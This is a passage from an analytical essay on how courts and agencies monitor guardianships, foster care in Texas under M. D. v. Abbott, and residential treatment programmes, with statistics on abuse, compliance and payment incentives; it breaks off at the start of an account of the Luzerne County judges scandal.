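Nobody seems to have repeated that national review. In *Scan of the Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data Landscape*, Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) asked officials what they could count, not what was in the files. In early 2022 they interviewed 25 people, mostly court staff, from 16 states and two national organisations. They then sent a survey to more than 200 people, and 34 answered some or all of it.

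Respondents from at least 14 states said their courts could readily count the guardianships they oversaw. This seems to be recent progress, since a Senate committee found in 2018 that very few states could. However, the answers came from only 20 states, and officials who lack these figures have less reason to respond, so the other 30 states are probably worse at counting their guardianships.

None of the state officials could say how much confirmed abuse there was. Officials in six states had already told GAO in 2016 that they didn't consistently track it, Business Insider reported. Much of the information exists but is "trapped in the file", as several officials put it, so someone would have to open and read each PDF. Counting removed guardians wouldn't show how much abuse there was, because judges also remove guardians who fall ill.

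In one state with an advanced computer system, auditors review guardians' accounts and send their concerns to the local judge, but don't learn what the judge does next. An official there told Teaster and colleagues that judges had approved accounts the auditors had flagged. The main criticism of courts is that they can't see what guardians are doing. Courts in this state can see more than most, but its wards may be no safer as a result.

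### Examiners in New York City and auditors in Texas

New York City has the same problem. ProPublica counted 157 court examiners there, with an average of about 111 wards each. An examiner who did nothing else could give each ward two working days a year. A judge there has roughly 1,300 wards and, even with no other cases, could give each one less than an hour and a half a year. But more examiners would not have helped in Yvonne Murphy's case, because an examiner had already warned the court about her.

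Texas has reviewed more guardianship files than anyone else. Since 2019 a state team has been reviewing every guardianship case, county by county, and has finished 249 of the 254 counties. Texas Courts' *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* covers first reviews in two counties and return visits to 22 counties that had done badly on their first review.

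| Fiscal year 2025 | First reviews | Follow-up reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| Files reviewed | 913 | 6,677 | 7,590 |
| Files the team recommended closing | 205 | 2,716 | 2,921 |
| Active cases | 708 | 3,961 | 4,669 |
| Active cases out of compliance | 176 (25%) | 1,393 (35%) | 1,569 (34%) |
| Wards found to have died | 28 | 446 | 474 |

"Out of compliance" means the file lacked something the law requires, such as an inventory or an annual account. The 34% is a share of active cases, and it would be 21% as a share of all the files reviewed.

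The 474 dead wards are the best evidence that courts weren't checking on wards, because a court that followed up on missing reports would soon have learned of the deaths. Most of these cases are probably innocent, since a daughter who has just buried her mother may not think to write to the court, but a dishonest guardian could go on collecting a dead ward's pension. An official in one state told Teaster and colleagues that reviewers there had found 5,000 dead wards in five years, who had "been deceased for years".

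Of the 474 wards, 446 were in counties the Texas team had reviewed before. Some of them must have died since the first visit, but that would mean the courts still had no reliable way to learn of a death. The team also thought 38% of all the files should be closed. At that rate nationally, the 1.3 million cases would shrink to about 800,000, but the real correction is probably smaller because most of these counties were chosen for their poor records.

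Texas found almost no abuse. Its table of fraud, abuse and exploitation for the year lists nine concerns about a ward's well-being and zeros for everything else. The table appears with the results of the first reviews and has the same footnote, so it probably covers only those 913 files and leaves out the 6,677 in the weaker counties. Even if the 708 active cases among the 913 were typical, finding no fraud in them would not rule out a rate of about 0.4%, which would produce no cases 5% of the time. That rate counts only fraud a reviewer would recognise, and if reviewers recognise one fraud in ten, the true rate could be about 4%.

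The follow-up visits are the closest thing to a test of monitoring. Compliance rose by an average of 11%, and courts had resolved about half of the cases the team had marked for immediate attention. This is encouraging, but the team had picked these counties for their bad results. Some bad results have temporary causes, such as a vacant clerk's job, so counties chosen this way will usually look better the next time even if nobody intervenes. Hardly any unreviewed counties are left to compare them with, either.

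The improvement was uneven too. In the ten most improved counties, the number of cases out of compliance fell by 533, from 1,198 to 665. One county accounted for 237 of that drop, while another went only from 132 to 128. Most of the remaining twelve counties probably changed little.

Texas also asked seven counties to report what they had done in the 180 days after their first review. Two didn't reply. The other five said they had acted on 94% of the recommendations to close a case, but nobody had yet checked their answers. Closing a dead ward's file is also the easiest recommendation to carry out.

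All of these results concern paperwork. Compliance matters because courts can't review accounts that guardians don't file, but no figure from Texas shows that wards lost less money or lived better after the visits.

### Criminal records in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania has tracked guardianships in a statewide electronic system since 2018. At the start of 2026, the Office of Elder Justice in the Courts counted 21,407 relatives and other lay guardians, 348 professional guardians and agencies, and more than $2.3 billion in assets. The average was about $112,000 for each of the 20,666 active cases. At that average, 1.3 million cases would involve about $146 billion, nearly three times Uekert's minimum. The total amount of money is therefore about as uncertain as the number of wards.

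Since July 2025 the system has automatically checked guardians' Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers and dates of birth against the state courts' case records. When a guardian is charged with a crime, the system alerts the courts overseeing that guardian's cases. Those courts previously depended on guardians to report their own charges. A continuing check like this would also have helped in California, where Donna Bogdanovich kept her cases after her arrest.

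The campaigner Marian Kornicki reports that the system has flagged "hundreds" of guardians, which she treats in *The Truth About Training* (2026) as the courts' own evidence of abuse. But hundreds is at most a few per cent of the nearly 22,000 guardians, and the matching also picks up civil suits and landlord-tenant disputes, which many honest people have been involved in. She raises a more useful question when she asks how many wards those guardians have and what happened to them. A county official told the Office of Elder Justice in the Courts that the alerts had led her office to review cases where a ward's welfare could be at risk, but there seems to be no published count of guardians whom judges removed or investigated as a result.

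The matching also finds only guardians whom someone else has already caught. It would miss a guardian who empties his mother's account without anyone noticing, because there is no criminal charge to match.

On 2 December 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of Aging and its courts announced an agreement to share concerns about guardians. The Bradford Era's *State agencies partner to strengthen protections for older adults* (2026) reports that the Office of Elder Justice in the Courts will be the main contact for Area Agencies on Aging, the local bodies that serve older people. Kornicki, who says the programme starts in 2027, dismisses it as training and "a phone number to call". That seems too harsh, because a phone number would help courts learn of reports against guardians, though they would still have to act on them. Officials from only five of the 16 states told Teaster and colleagues that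 adult protective services contact the court when someone reports a guardian, and one said a court might have "no idea that an investigation is pending".

### What a file can reveal

Courts can catch a good deal by checking their files carefully. Two of the states in the interviews have electronic filing systems that flag suspicious accounts, for example when spending exceeds income, when the guardian makes gifts, or when a house appears in property records but not in the inventory. An official in another state compares each report with the previous year's. If it is "basically a photocopy", the court sends someone to visit or asks the guardian to come in.

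One official mentioned "about 33 financial abuse flags", and with that many, false alarms become a problem. Suppose each flag wrongly marks 2% of honest accounts, independently of the others. The chance that an honest account raises at least one flag is then 1 − 0.98³³, or about 49%. A state with 20,000 honest guardians would have to look into nearly 10,000 of them every year. Real flags overlap, so the true number would probably be lower, but courts still need trained people to work out which flags matter.

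The larger weakness is that guardians write most of what the court reads. A false account that adds up is harder to notice than a missing one. In Texas, a guardian who steals carefully may file on time every year and count as compliant, while an honest but disorganised relative counts as a problem. It is much harder to deceive an auditor who uses records the guardian didn't produce. One local programme finds discrepancies by getting information directly from banks and comparing it with what the conservator reported.

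Even bank records might not have shown that Norman Weinstock lacked most of the clothes April Parks said she had bought him, because they show what a guardian spent but not what the ward received. Someone would have had to check his wardrobe. An audit would not have helped Steven Stryker either, because a do-not-resuscitate order does not appear in financial records.

Visits can fill some of these gaps. One state covered in the interviews sends a trained visitor to see every ward once every three years, and Cumberland County in Pennsylvania has planned a pilot with volunteer lawyers. Most courts have no such programme. Three years is also a long gap between visits, and a visitor can be misled if the guardian is in the room.

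Judges already knew about some problems, such as Angelique Friend's conflict of interest and Britney Spears's complaints. Better monitoring would probably stop a good deal of crude theft, but it does much less about harm that a judge has seen and allowed.

### Why courts spend so little on monitoring

Most lawsuits end when the judge decides them, and courts measure their performance on that basis. One official told Teaster and colleagues that judges in the official's state "are rated against" the time they take to dispose of a case, so the court records a guardianship as closed once it has appointed the guardian. The court's records then show no open case to supervise, and a judge who spends an afternoon reviewing old guardianship accounts falls behind on the cases that count toward the rating.

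In most lawsuits, judges don't have to look for misconduct themselves, because each side has a reason to point out what the other has done wrong. After a guardian is appointed, there may be no other side. If the ward can't complain and has no family, the court hears only from the guardian, and if the guardian files nothing, the court has no immediate problem to deal with.

Money is another obstacle. In all but 17 states, guardianship cases go to general courts, where they are a small part of the docket alongside crimes, divorces and traffic offences. Many of these courts depend on local funding, and some state offices have no authority over what data the courts collect. A county that hires an auditor pays the salary, but the savings go to wards. When a ward's money runs out, Medicaid often pays for the nursing home. The federal and state governments fund Medicaid, so the governments with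 the most to gain from an auditor are usually not the ones that would have to pay for one.

In Texas, 12 counties have specialised probate courts that must employ an auditor and an investigator. The other 242 have no such staff. Texas Courts says the specialised courts usually do better. However, the first reviews in fiscal 2025 covered one court of each kind, and the specialised one did slightly worse, with 26% of its active cases out of compliance against 21%. The county courts in the follow-up reviews did worse than either, at 35%, but the reviewers had picked those counties for their poor records. One specialised court is weak evidence, but its result suggests that having the staff isn't enough to keep cases in compliance.

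Federal money has helped in some states. In 2021, seven states received grants to improve their guardianship systems, and three more did in 2022. Pennsylvania's three-year grant ended in August 2025, with a one-year extension to continue work that included monitoring. Courts that handle child abuse and neglect have had a permanent federal programme of this kind since 1993. In 2011, Uekert and Van Duizend reported calls for an equivalent programme for adult guardianship.

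A state-run team like the one in Texas avoids some of these problems because the state pays for it and the auditors don't work for the judge whose files they read. If a judge ignores their report in a way that seems to be misconduct, the head of the state's court office may notify the commission that disciplines judges. Few other systems give auditors anyone else to turn to when a judge ignores their findings.

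Texas now plans to give each of its 19 team members a fixed territory, partly to build "long-term collaborative relationships" with local courts. Auditors who return to the same courthouse every year will know its files better and waste less time. But they will also have to stay on good terms with its judges, which could make it harder to report a judge.

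## Foster children in state care under federal court oversight

The Texas auditors who review adult guardianships can do little when a judge ignores their findings. Foster children in the same state have a much stronger overseer, a federal court. For about seven years, its monitors have read case files and visited the places where the children live, and the judge can fine the state for disobeying orders. The state is the children's guardian and isn't trying to make money from them. If profit and weak supervision were the main causes of abuse and neglect, these children should be fairly safe.

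### How a state becomes a guardian

When child protection workers in Texas decide that a child isn't safe at home, the state asks a court for temporary custody. It then has a year, or eighteen months with an extension, to return the child to the family, find a permanent home with a relative or arrange an adoption. If none of these works, the state becomes the child's long-term legal custodian. *M. D. v. Abbott* (Clement, 2018), the appeals court's main opinion in the Texas case, put the number of such children at about 12,000. Agency staff had the sense that "the clock stops ticking" once children entered long-term custody. The state then reviewed their plans less often and no longer had to give them a lawyer.

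Children can't sue on their own, so adults called next friends sue for them. In a class action, a few named children represent all children in the same position, including those who will enter care later. If the state settles, the judge can approve the settlement as a consent decree, which a court can enforce like any other order. If the state fights and loses, as Texas did, the judge can impose an injunction. Either order can require the state to hand over data and accept monitors who report to the judge. If a state official disobeys, the judge can hold the official in contempt and impose fines.

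The children have to prove a great deal to get that far. A state generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence, but it takes one on when it removes a child from home. Even then, the child has a constitutional right only to "personal security and reasonably safe living conditions", not to good care. The children must also show that officials were deliberately indifferent rather than just careless, meaning that the officials knew of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregarded it.

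### What the court found in Texas

Next friends filed the case in March 2011. In December 2015, after a two-week trial, Judge Janis Graham Jack ruled for the children and wrote that they often left care "more damaged than when they entered", according to The Texas Tribune's *Foster Care in Texas*.

Caseworkers were supposed to find each child a suitable home, arrange services and visit every month. The Child Welfare League of America recommends 12 to 15 children per worker. In June 2014 nearly half of the state's caseworkers had 21 or more, and almost a tenth had at least 31. When a caseworker couldn't make a visit, the agency sent an "I See You" worker, whose main job was to confirm that the child "is still there". These workers kept changing and often met the children without privacy, and the children didn't feel comfortable telling them about problems.

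The state kept its records in several databases and on paper, and the files on 20 children totaled more than 350,000 pages. A caseworker placed one child, D.I., in a home with a 16-year-old boy who had sexually abused a younger boy several years earlier. The caseworker had no practical way to learn about the earlier abuse, and the 16-year-old went on to abuse D.I.

Senior officials knew much more than that caseworker did. Courthouse News reported that warnings that Texas had too few caseworkers had appeared in studies and internal audits since 1996. Better information would have helped D.I., but a lack of information doesn't explain two decades of understaffing.

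### How the appeals court narrowed the orders

Jack rejected the state's candidates for special master and appointed two others to study the system and propose reforms, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). In January 2018 she issued a broad injunction. That October the appeals court agreed that heavy caseloads and poor oversight of foster placements violated the children's rights, but it struck down her cap of 17 children per caseworker and a ban on placing foster children in large group homes, according to The Texas Tribune's *Federal appeals court finds Texas foster kids were endangered* (2018).

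In 2019 the appeals court removed an order to build a single computer system for the children's records, which might have let D.I.'s caseworker see the older boy's history. In 2020 it reversed Jack again because she had changed the injunction after it told her not to. These rulings follow from the Constitution's limited protections, under which a federal judge can order a state to stop endangering children but not to adopt every measure that would make them safer.

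### What the monitors found

One order that survived requires the state to finish investigating serious reports of abuse within 30 days unless it records a good reason for delay. To check compliance, the monitors read the investigation files themselves. In 2019 they found that 21% of investigations complied. Compliance rose to 73% in a period spanning 2021 and 2022, and to 84% in one spanning 2022 and 2023. There is no comparison with a similar state that had no monitors, but such a large rise on the exact measure they were checking is good evidence that outside monitoring worked.

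The children's lives improved less clearly. When Texas had no licensed home or facility for a child, it housed the child in an unlicensed place such as a motel or a rented house. The monitors wrote at least three reports on these "children without placement". According to one set of findings, reported in The Texas Tribune's *Texas foster care children exposed to sexual abuse*, children in unlicensed placements were exposed to sexual abuse, neglected and given the wrong medication. Stricter safety enforcement can worsen the shortage of licensed placements, because children who leave dangerous facilities need somewhere else to live.

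Three reports filed in June 2026, covering 2023 and 2024, were mixed too. The Gilmer Mirror's *Unsafe homes and a child death still dog Texas’ foster care system* (2026), a reprinted Texas Tribune story, says that more than 82% of caseloads for children in long-term care were within the standard of 14 to 17 children per worker. But the monitors described a foster father who pointed a gun at children to discipline them, and a facility that isolated children for days or weeks. An 11-year-old boy died at a cinema after complaining of pain for hours before the outing. The state's investigation found eight of his caretakers negligent.

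Caseloads have probably fallen partly because fewer children are in care. Texas now has about 6,800 children in long-term care, 43% fewer than in 2018. If the numbers in temporary care fell at the same rate, a worker who once had 26 children would now have about 15, even if the state had hired nobody. Langford (2026), in *Texas seeks dismissal of 15-year-old foster care lawsuit*, reports that removals from home have fallen by nearly half, partly because of a 2021 law. Smaller caseloads help the children in care, but they don't show whether the children who stayed at home are safe.

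### The fines and the removal of the judge

In April 2024 Jack held the head of the state's Health and Human Services Commission in contempt, the third contempt finding against Texas in the case. She found that one of the commission's investigative units had mishandled 38 allegations of abuse involving 13 children in certain programmes for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. She fined the commission $100,000 a day until it certified that its investigations complied with her orders.

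The appeals court soon blocked the fines, and in October 2024 it threw them out. In *M. D. v. Abbott*, Jones (2024) reasoned that the fines partly punished the state for past delays in investigations, which it could no longer correct. This made the fines a criminal penalty, which required a jury trial, and meant that they violated the state's immunity from fines for past conduct. Jones also found that Texas had substantially complied with the two orders at issue.

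That last finding depends on which investigations we count. The monitors examined 69 of the commission's investigations that had ended without confirming abuse, and disagreed with the outcome in 38 of them, or 55%. In an earlier system-wide sample of 954 investigations, they disagreed with only 5%. Jones called the commission's cases "just a drop in the bucket". If we add those 69 cases to the larger sample, along with 37 in which the commission did confirm abuse, the monitors disagreed with about 8% of the total. But that overall rate understates the risk of error for a disabled child whose complaint goes to the commission.

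The panel also removed Jack from the case. She had urged the children's lawyers to seek contempt and asked the heads of two state agencies whether they had "ever seen the inside of a jail cell". She had also told the state that it needed full, not substantial, compliance to end the monitoring.

In *M. D. v. Abbott* (2025), the full Fifth Circuit voted 9 to 5 not to rehear the case. Judge Stephen Higginson, dissenting with three colleagues, argued that the panel could have deleted the backward-looking part of the order and kept the rest. He also objected that the panel never said how much compliance counts as substantial, and that Jack's long familiarity with the case made her well suited to it. His point about compliance seems right. But Jack's remarks gave the state good reason to doubt that she would treat it fairly, and a judge who loses a party's trust puts the whole remedy at risk. Legal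 experts who spoke to The Texas Lawbook thought the reversal was legally solid but were stunned by the panel's indifference to the remaining problems.

The overseers also had conflicts of interest. The monitors earn fees for as long as the oversight lasts. When the state challenged their bills, Jack replied, "I am monitoring the monitors", according to Texas Public Radio (2023). The state's lead lawyer, Allyson Ho, is married to a judge on the appeals court, who took no part in the vote on rehearing.

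### Whether the abuse figures can be trusted

Abuse rates are the obvious test of foster care, but they depend on how abuse is counted. The federal benchmark for maltreatment in care is about 9 confirmed incidents per 100,000 days, or roughly 33 a year for every 1,000 children in care. New Jersey's court settlement set a limit of 0.49% of children, or about 5 per 1,000. But New Jersey counted only abuse by foster parents and facility staff, while the federal measure also covers other people, such as a parent on a visit. New Jersey's rate was also based on the number of children, many of whom spent only part of the year in care, while the federal rate is based on days in care. These differences could explain most of the apparent gap.

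The Texas figures had a more serious flaw. The state recorded abuse of one child by another as "negligent supervision", so the abuse rate it reported to the federal government and the court did not include the abuse of D.I. Internal reviewers also found many errors in a sample of cases that investigators had closed as "unable to determine".

The contempt case gives a rough idea of how large the undercount can be. The commission had confirmed abuse or neglect in 37 investigations during the period the monitors reviewed. If abuse or neglect also occurred in all 38 disputed cases, the true number was about twice the official one. That is an upper limit for the cases the monitors read, since they could disagree with an outcome without being sure that abuse had occurred. The estimate also leaves out unreported abuse.

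A falling rate is therefore weak evidence of safety when the agency that looks after the children also decides which complaints to confirm. A rising rate can even be a good sign. Texas has cut waiting times on its abuse hotline, which should lead to more reports even if no more children are being hurt. Caseloads are harder to distort, though Clement found reason to doubt the state's figures on those too. The monitors' own reading of the files is the best evidence available.

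### Where the case stands

On 6 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the children's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *M.D. v. Abbott*. The new judge, Randy Crane, held a hearing in October 2026 on the state's request to end the oversight. He does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Texas argues that it has done enough. Langford (2026), in *State makes case to end court-monitoring of foster care system*, reports that the state has spent more than $320 million on court-ordered improvements since 2019, including $66 million on the monitors. The monitoring comes to roughly $1,300 a year for each child now in long-term care. Texas also employs 60 people to compile the data the monitors require. Audrey O'Neill, who runs the child welfare agency, testified that the reforms were "substantial and permanent".

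The state also objects to judges running public agencies. Jones wrote that federal judges lack the training to manage state services and must not become their permanent superintendents. The longer an injunction lasts, the more it takes spending decisions away from elected officials. This is a reasonable worry, but foster children can't vote, and elected officials had failed to fix the caseloads despite repeated warnings.

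The children's lead lawyer, Paul Yetter, accepts that care has improved but says the reforms are "in progress, not done". It is unclear whether Texas would keep publishing as much about the children's conditions if the case ended. Keeping independent inspections and public reports for a few years after lifting the other orders would address much of the state's objection and show whether the improvements last.

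### New Jersey and Baltimore

New Jersey shows that a state can leave federal court oversight. Children's lawyers sued in 1999, and the state settled in 2003. The first settlement went badly, so in 2006 the two sides agreed to a new one that started with basics such as hiring and training caseworkers. The state also created a separate children's department. Its first head, Kevin Ryan, later worked for Judge Jack in Texas, first as a special master and then as a monitor. By the time the court ended its oversight of New Jersey in 2023, nearly all caseworkers met the caseload standard, and the number of children in placement had fallen from more than 10,000 to about 3,000.

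Baltimore's foster children sued in 1984 and won a consent decree in 1988. Nearly twenty years later, their lawyers returned to court, alleging that the foster care agency still wasn't complying. The two sides rewrote the decree in 2009, and it was still in force in 2024.

New Jersey's governor and agency leaders wanted the reforms by 2006, which probably mattered as much as the court did. A state with willing leaders is likely to improve faster and leave oversight sooner, so its success doesn't show what a court can do when leaders are unwilling. Baltimore's agency stayed under a court order for decades while its leaders failed to satisfy it.

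### Whether profit was the cause

The appeals court upheld two violations in Texas. The state employed too few caseworkers and supervised its placements badly. These are incentive problems, even though the officials responsible earned nothing extra from either failure and nobody was billing a ward. The state saved money by hiring fewer caseworkers, and the agency had a reason to tolerate bad homes because it needed the beds. The monitors reported in 2026 that some homes the state had recommended closing had reopened under a different private agency.

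Private organisations managed about 90% of the placements available to the state in 2018, so much of the harm probably happened in homes that the state paid for but didn't run. Texas has since been handing casework to private contractors too, and they now look after about 61% of its foster children. The monitors found that all three regional contractors they examined had caseloads above the standard. In July 2026 the state cancelled the contract of the largest, EMPOWER, after child deaths, according to *Texas bet on privatized foster care. EMPOWER tested its limits* (Osibamowo, 2026).

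EMPOWER's failure isn't good evidence about the effects of profit, because Texas law requires these regional contractors to be non-profit or governmental bodies. A non-profit still needs to keep its contract and balance its budget, but it has no shareholders to pay. Staffing was a more direct problem, because the state told its caseworkers to join EMPOWER or leave, and many who joined soon quit. For-profit treatment centres, where some foster children are sent, are a better test of the profit explanation.

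The unlicensed placements are the strongest evidence that neglect can happen without a profit motive. State caseworkers supervised many of those children themselves, in shifts, on top of their ordinary work.

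## Money paid for placing children: residential treatment companies and the Luzerne County judges

Texas made no profit from its foster children, but companies that run residential treatment centres are paid for every day a child stays. In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, two judges took money from the builder and a co-owner of private detention centres while one of the judges was sending children there. The children didn't pay for their own care, so nobody could profit by draining their savings. If badly designed payments cause abuse, they must have done so in a different way here than in April Parks's case.

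### How a treatment centre makes money

A residential treatment centre houses children with serious psychiatric or behavioural problems and is supposed to treat them until they can go home. Medicaid, child welfare agencies, school districts or parents usually pay a fixed daily rate. *At Finance Committee Hearing, Wyden Sounds Alarm on Taxpayer-Funded Abuse* (Wyden, 2024) puts some Medicaid rates above $1,200 a day, or at least $438,000 a year for one bed. Mother Jones' *New Senate Report Blasts Residential Treatment Facilities That “Treat Children as Payouts”* explains that daily rates reward companies for filling large buildings.

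Some invented figures show why. Suppose a centre with 100 beds gets $500 a day per child. It spends $50 a day on each child's food and supplies, and $35,000 a day on staff and the building, however many children it has. It breaks even at about 78 children. Each child beyond that adds $450 a day in profit, or about $164,000 a year. Cutting one round-the-clock post paid at $20 an hour saves about $175,000 a year. Filling beds and cutting staff both raise profit, and both leave fewer adults per child. Wyden quoted a co-founder of Vivant, one of the larger operators: "you can make money in this business if you control staffing."

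A daily rate also gives the centre a reason to keep a child who is ready to leave. That reason is weaker when there is a waiting list, because another child will fill the bed. But a waiting list makes it harder for a state to take a child out of a bad centre, as Texas found when it had to house foster children in motels.

### What the Senate inquiry found

In 2022 the Senate Finance Committee, which handles Medicaid legislation, began investigating four operators of residential treatment facilities: Universal Health Services, Acadia Healthcare, Devereux Advanced Behavioral Health and Vivant Behavioral Healthcare. Its staff read 25,000 pages of company documents and visited facilities. The committee published its report, *Warehouses of Neglect*, in June 2024.

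The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Investigation Exposes Systemic Taxpayer-Funded Child Abuse and Neglect* summarises the findings. Children in these centres regularly suffered physical, sexual and verbal abuse. Many staff were unqualified or poorly trained, and staffing failures contributed to some children's deaths. Staff too often ignored federal rules on restraint (holding a child down, for example) and seclusion (confining a child alone), and some centres used these methods daily. Children often didn't get the treatment public money paid for. The committee also referred its findings to the Justice Department as possible fraud, citing breaches of the restraint rules.

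The hospitals in the report included Cumberland, a children's hospital in Virginia owned by Universal Health Services. WTVR (2024) reported that a court convicted a Cumberland employee of felony wounding for pouring hot water on a patient. In September 2024 a Virginia jury awarded $360 million to three former patients who had sued over sexual abuse there.

The Senate Finance Committee called the risk of harm "endemic to the operating model", but its published findings don't fully support that claim. The committee chose large companies after abuse allegations had mounted, gave no overall rate of abuse, and didn't compare these centres with similar ones paid in another way. Devereux is also a non-profit, so if children suffered there in the same ways, shareholders can't be the whole explanation. But a non-profit that is paid by the day still loses money when a bed is empty, and the committee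 reported that Devereux got 95% of its treatment-centre revenue from Medicaid.

There is better evidence that money influenced who went into these centres. The Senate Finance Committee found that a significant portion of the foster children in them had no demonstrated behavioural health needs. They were probably there because a child welfare agency needed somewhere to put them. The company was paid for each day they stayed, so neither it nor the agency had much reason to ask whether they belonged there.

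### The companies' reply

Universal Health Services (2024) called the report "incomplete and misleading" and denied putting profit ahead of safety. It said it had given the committee more than 12,000 pages of documents. All its centres are accredited, and most get at least one licensing inspection a year. A psychiatrist, psychologist or advanced nurse practitioner must certify that each child needs residential care, and most of the psychiatrists are not employees. This certification answers part of the committee's point about unnecessary placements, although outside psychiatrists may still depend on the centre for work.

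The company also reported that 84% of adolescents and 93% of younger children improved in 2023. These figures cover only patients who answered its surveys, and the company didn't say how many did. Children usually enter treatment when things are at their worst, so many would probably improve somewhat without treatment.

Its other main figure is a "net promoter score" of about 30, which it described as "Very Good/Great". Companies calculate this score by asking people how likely they are to recommend a service, then subtracting the percentage who give low marks from the percentage who give very high ones. A score of 30 could mean that 30% were enthusiastic and nobody was unhappy, or that 65% were enthusiastic and 35% were unhappy. A score like this might be enough to judge a hotel, but it is weak evidence of whether staff injured some of the children.

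Disability Scoop published replies from Universal Health Services, Acadia and Devereux in *Residential Facilities Put Kids With IDD At Risk, Senate Investigators Say*, but couldn't reach Vivant. The National Association for Behavioral Healthcare, the industry's trade body, defended the centres' care as often life-saving in *NABH Comments on the Critical Role of Youth Residential Treatment Facilities* (2024). Wyden himself accepted that some centres perform well, according to Fitzgerald and Tiano's *Senate Investigation Slams Residential Treatment Centers for Children as ‘Warehouses of Neglect’* (2024).

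Universal Health Services also said that some children stay too long because there is no care for them at home. That is plausible, and the lack of care is mainly the states' failure. The committee seemed to agree in part, since it asked states to use community services more.

### Programmes that parents pay for

Children can be harmed even when their parents, rather than strangers, pay for the placement. *Residential Treatment Programs* (Kutz and O'Connell, 2007) reports GAO's investigation of ten deaths between 1990 and 2004 in private wilderness camps, boot camps and similar programmes. In three of the cases, the parents paid between about $18,500 and $25,600 (in 2007 dollars) for nine weeks. One couple took out a second mortgage.

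Their 16-year-old son fell ill around the eleventh day of a wilderness programme in Utah. Staff made him go on for another 20 days with what turned out to be a perforated ulcer, and his weight fell from 131 to 108 pounds. In 2002, a 14-year-old boy in another Utah programme collapsed in the desert heat, and a staff member hid behind a tree for ten minutes to see whether he was faking.

The ten deaths show that a payer who loves the child may not be able to protect them. The parents relied on what the programme told them. One brochure promised "highly trained survival experts", but the programme was new, and its staff got lost on their first trek. A 15-year-old girl died of dehydration. Because the ten cases were selected, they can't show how dangerous these programmes were overall. GAO found no national figures, and the closest it had were reports from 33 states of 1,619 staff members involved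 in abuse in public and private residential programmes in 2005.

These cases also give some support to the view that a few bad operators do much of the harm. The founder of the programme where the 15-year-old died had been an administrator at another Utah programme, where a 16-year-old girl died of heatstroke a month after the 15-year-old's death. Two former employees of that other programme started the one where the boy with the ulcer died. The founder of the first programme later joined a fourth, where a teenager also died. Four of the ten deaths happened in programmes linked by the same few people.

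The owner of the programme where the 16-year-old girl died was put on Utah's register of child abusers, which barred him from working in licensed facilities there. He opened programmes elsewhere, some of them abroad. A national register might have stopped him from working in other states, but not in other countries.

Parents who look for independent advice may not get it. GAO investigators called one referral service posing as three parents with very different children, and each time the service recommended the same Missouri boot camp. According to *Residential Programs* (Kutz, 2008), the service's owner was married to the camp's owner, which nobody mentioned on the calls. An agent at another service advised a father to tell his reluctant wife that the programme was "a college prep boarding school".

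### How programmes cut off complaints

Letting children phone home in private is an easy and fairly good check on a programme. WWASP Survivors' *What is a WWASP Program?*, a page by a group critical of one network of behaviour-modification schools, says that staff read and censored letters. New students couldn't phone their parents until they had advanced through the school's levels, which could take months or years. Staff listened to the calls and disconnected them if the student reported abuse. This account comes from former students and their allies, but the rules it describes would keep even attentive parents from learning about abuse.

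Kutz describes a New Jersey programme that went further and led the parents to disbelieve their son. When the boy arrived in 1994, aged 14, two patients questioned him for about six hours until he said he had used drugs. He later said he had made this up to end the interview. The programme used his answers to persuade his parents to enrol him. All his drug tests came back negative, but he said the programme never told his family.

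His father wouldn't miss work for the programme's long therapy meetings. The son said the programme then persuaded his mother to leave her husband and barred him from contact with his father. Over four years, staff restrained him more than 250 times. They kept him after he turned 18, although he asked to leave. He sued and settled for $3.75 million.

A programme can also lead parents to discount complaints by warning them that their child will lie to get home. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 10% chance that staff will abuse her son, and that he would complain 90% of the time if they did. If she thinks he would invent a complaint only 10% of the time if they didn't, hearing one should raise her estimate of the chance of abuse to 50%. If the programme convinces her that he would invent one 60% of the time, the same complaint should raise it only to about 14%. She may then leave him there,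 even though she has reasoned correctly from what the programme told her. The warning is persuasive partly because some teenagers do lie to get home.

Staff can make the same mistake. In 2005 a staff member at a Texas treatment centre held a 12-year-old boy who weighed 87 pounds face down. The boy said he couldn't breathe, and he died. The staff member told police that children "always say that they cannot breathe during a restraint." The boy was in state care and covered by Medicaid. In 2002 the centre had barred the same staff member from using restraints for a month after he injured another child. The centre stayed open until a second 12-year-old died in 2006.

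### Why public payers don't look, and what Congress did

Public agencies have more power than parents to inspect a centre, but they may not want to know what they would find. An agency that finds abuse has to move the child, often when it has nowhere else to place them. If the centre is in another state, visits are expensive, and the agency depends on that state's inspectors. Maine had sent adolescents to out-of-state centres run by the companies in the Senate inquiry. Bangor Daily News (2024) found that disability rights advocates had already warned state health officials about one of these programmes.

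According to Universal Health Services, the federal Medicaid agency inspects its centres at least once every five years, so a child could spend a year in one without a federal inspector visiting. The agency can also investigate complaints at any time, but a complaint must first reach someone outside the centre.

The rules also depend on who pays. Kutz explained in 2008 that psychiatric centres taking Medicaid money must follow federal limits on restraint and report deaths, but that no federal oversight law applied specifically to private programmes outside Medicaid. *Manipulating Parents* (2024), a law review note, reported that private residential facilities for minors still had no federal regulations.

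Congress passed the Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act in December 2024. It directs the Department of Health and Human Services to have the National Academies, a scientific body that advises the government, study youth residential programmes. The first report is due within three years, and more will follow over the next decade. The reports are meant to cover abuse, neglect and deaths, and to recommend improvements. The Act doesn't set staffing levels, limit restraint, or give children a right to a private phone call.

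Better data would help, since GAO couldn't find a national count in 2007. But Congress had known for 17 years that children were dying and that referral services had conflicts of interest, and a rule guaranteeing private calls would not have required another study.

### How the Luzerne County judges made their money

Mark Ciavarella was Luzerne County's juvenile court judge, and his friend Michael Conahan ran the courthouse as president judge. The Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice (2010), which Pennsylvania set up after the scandal, traced what the two judges did.

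In 2000 Ciavarella discussed a new private detention centre with Robert Powell, a local lawyer who became its co-owner, and introduced him to Robert Mericle, a builder. In January 2002 Conahan signed an agreement for the court to pay the centre, PA Child Care, rent of $1,314,000 a year. That December he closed the county's own detention centre by removing its funding. Ciavarella called the old building "an absolute dump". State inspectors had found it safe, and a county commissioner said repairs would have cost $2 million to $4 million.

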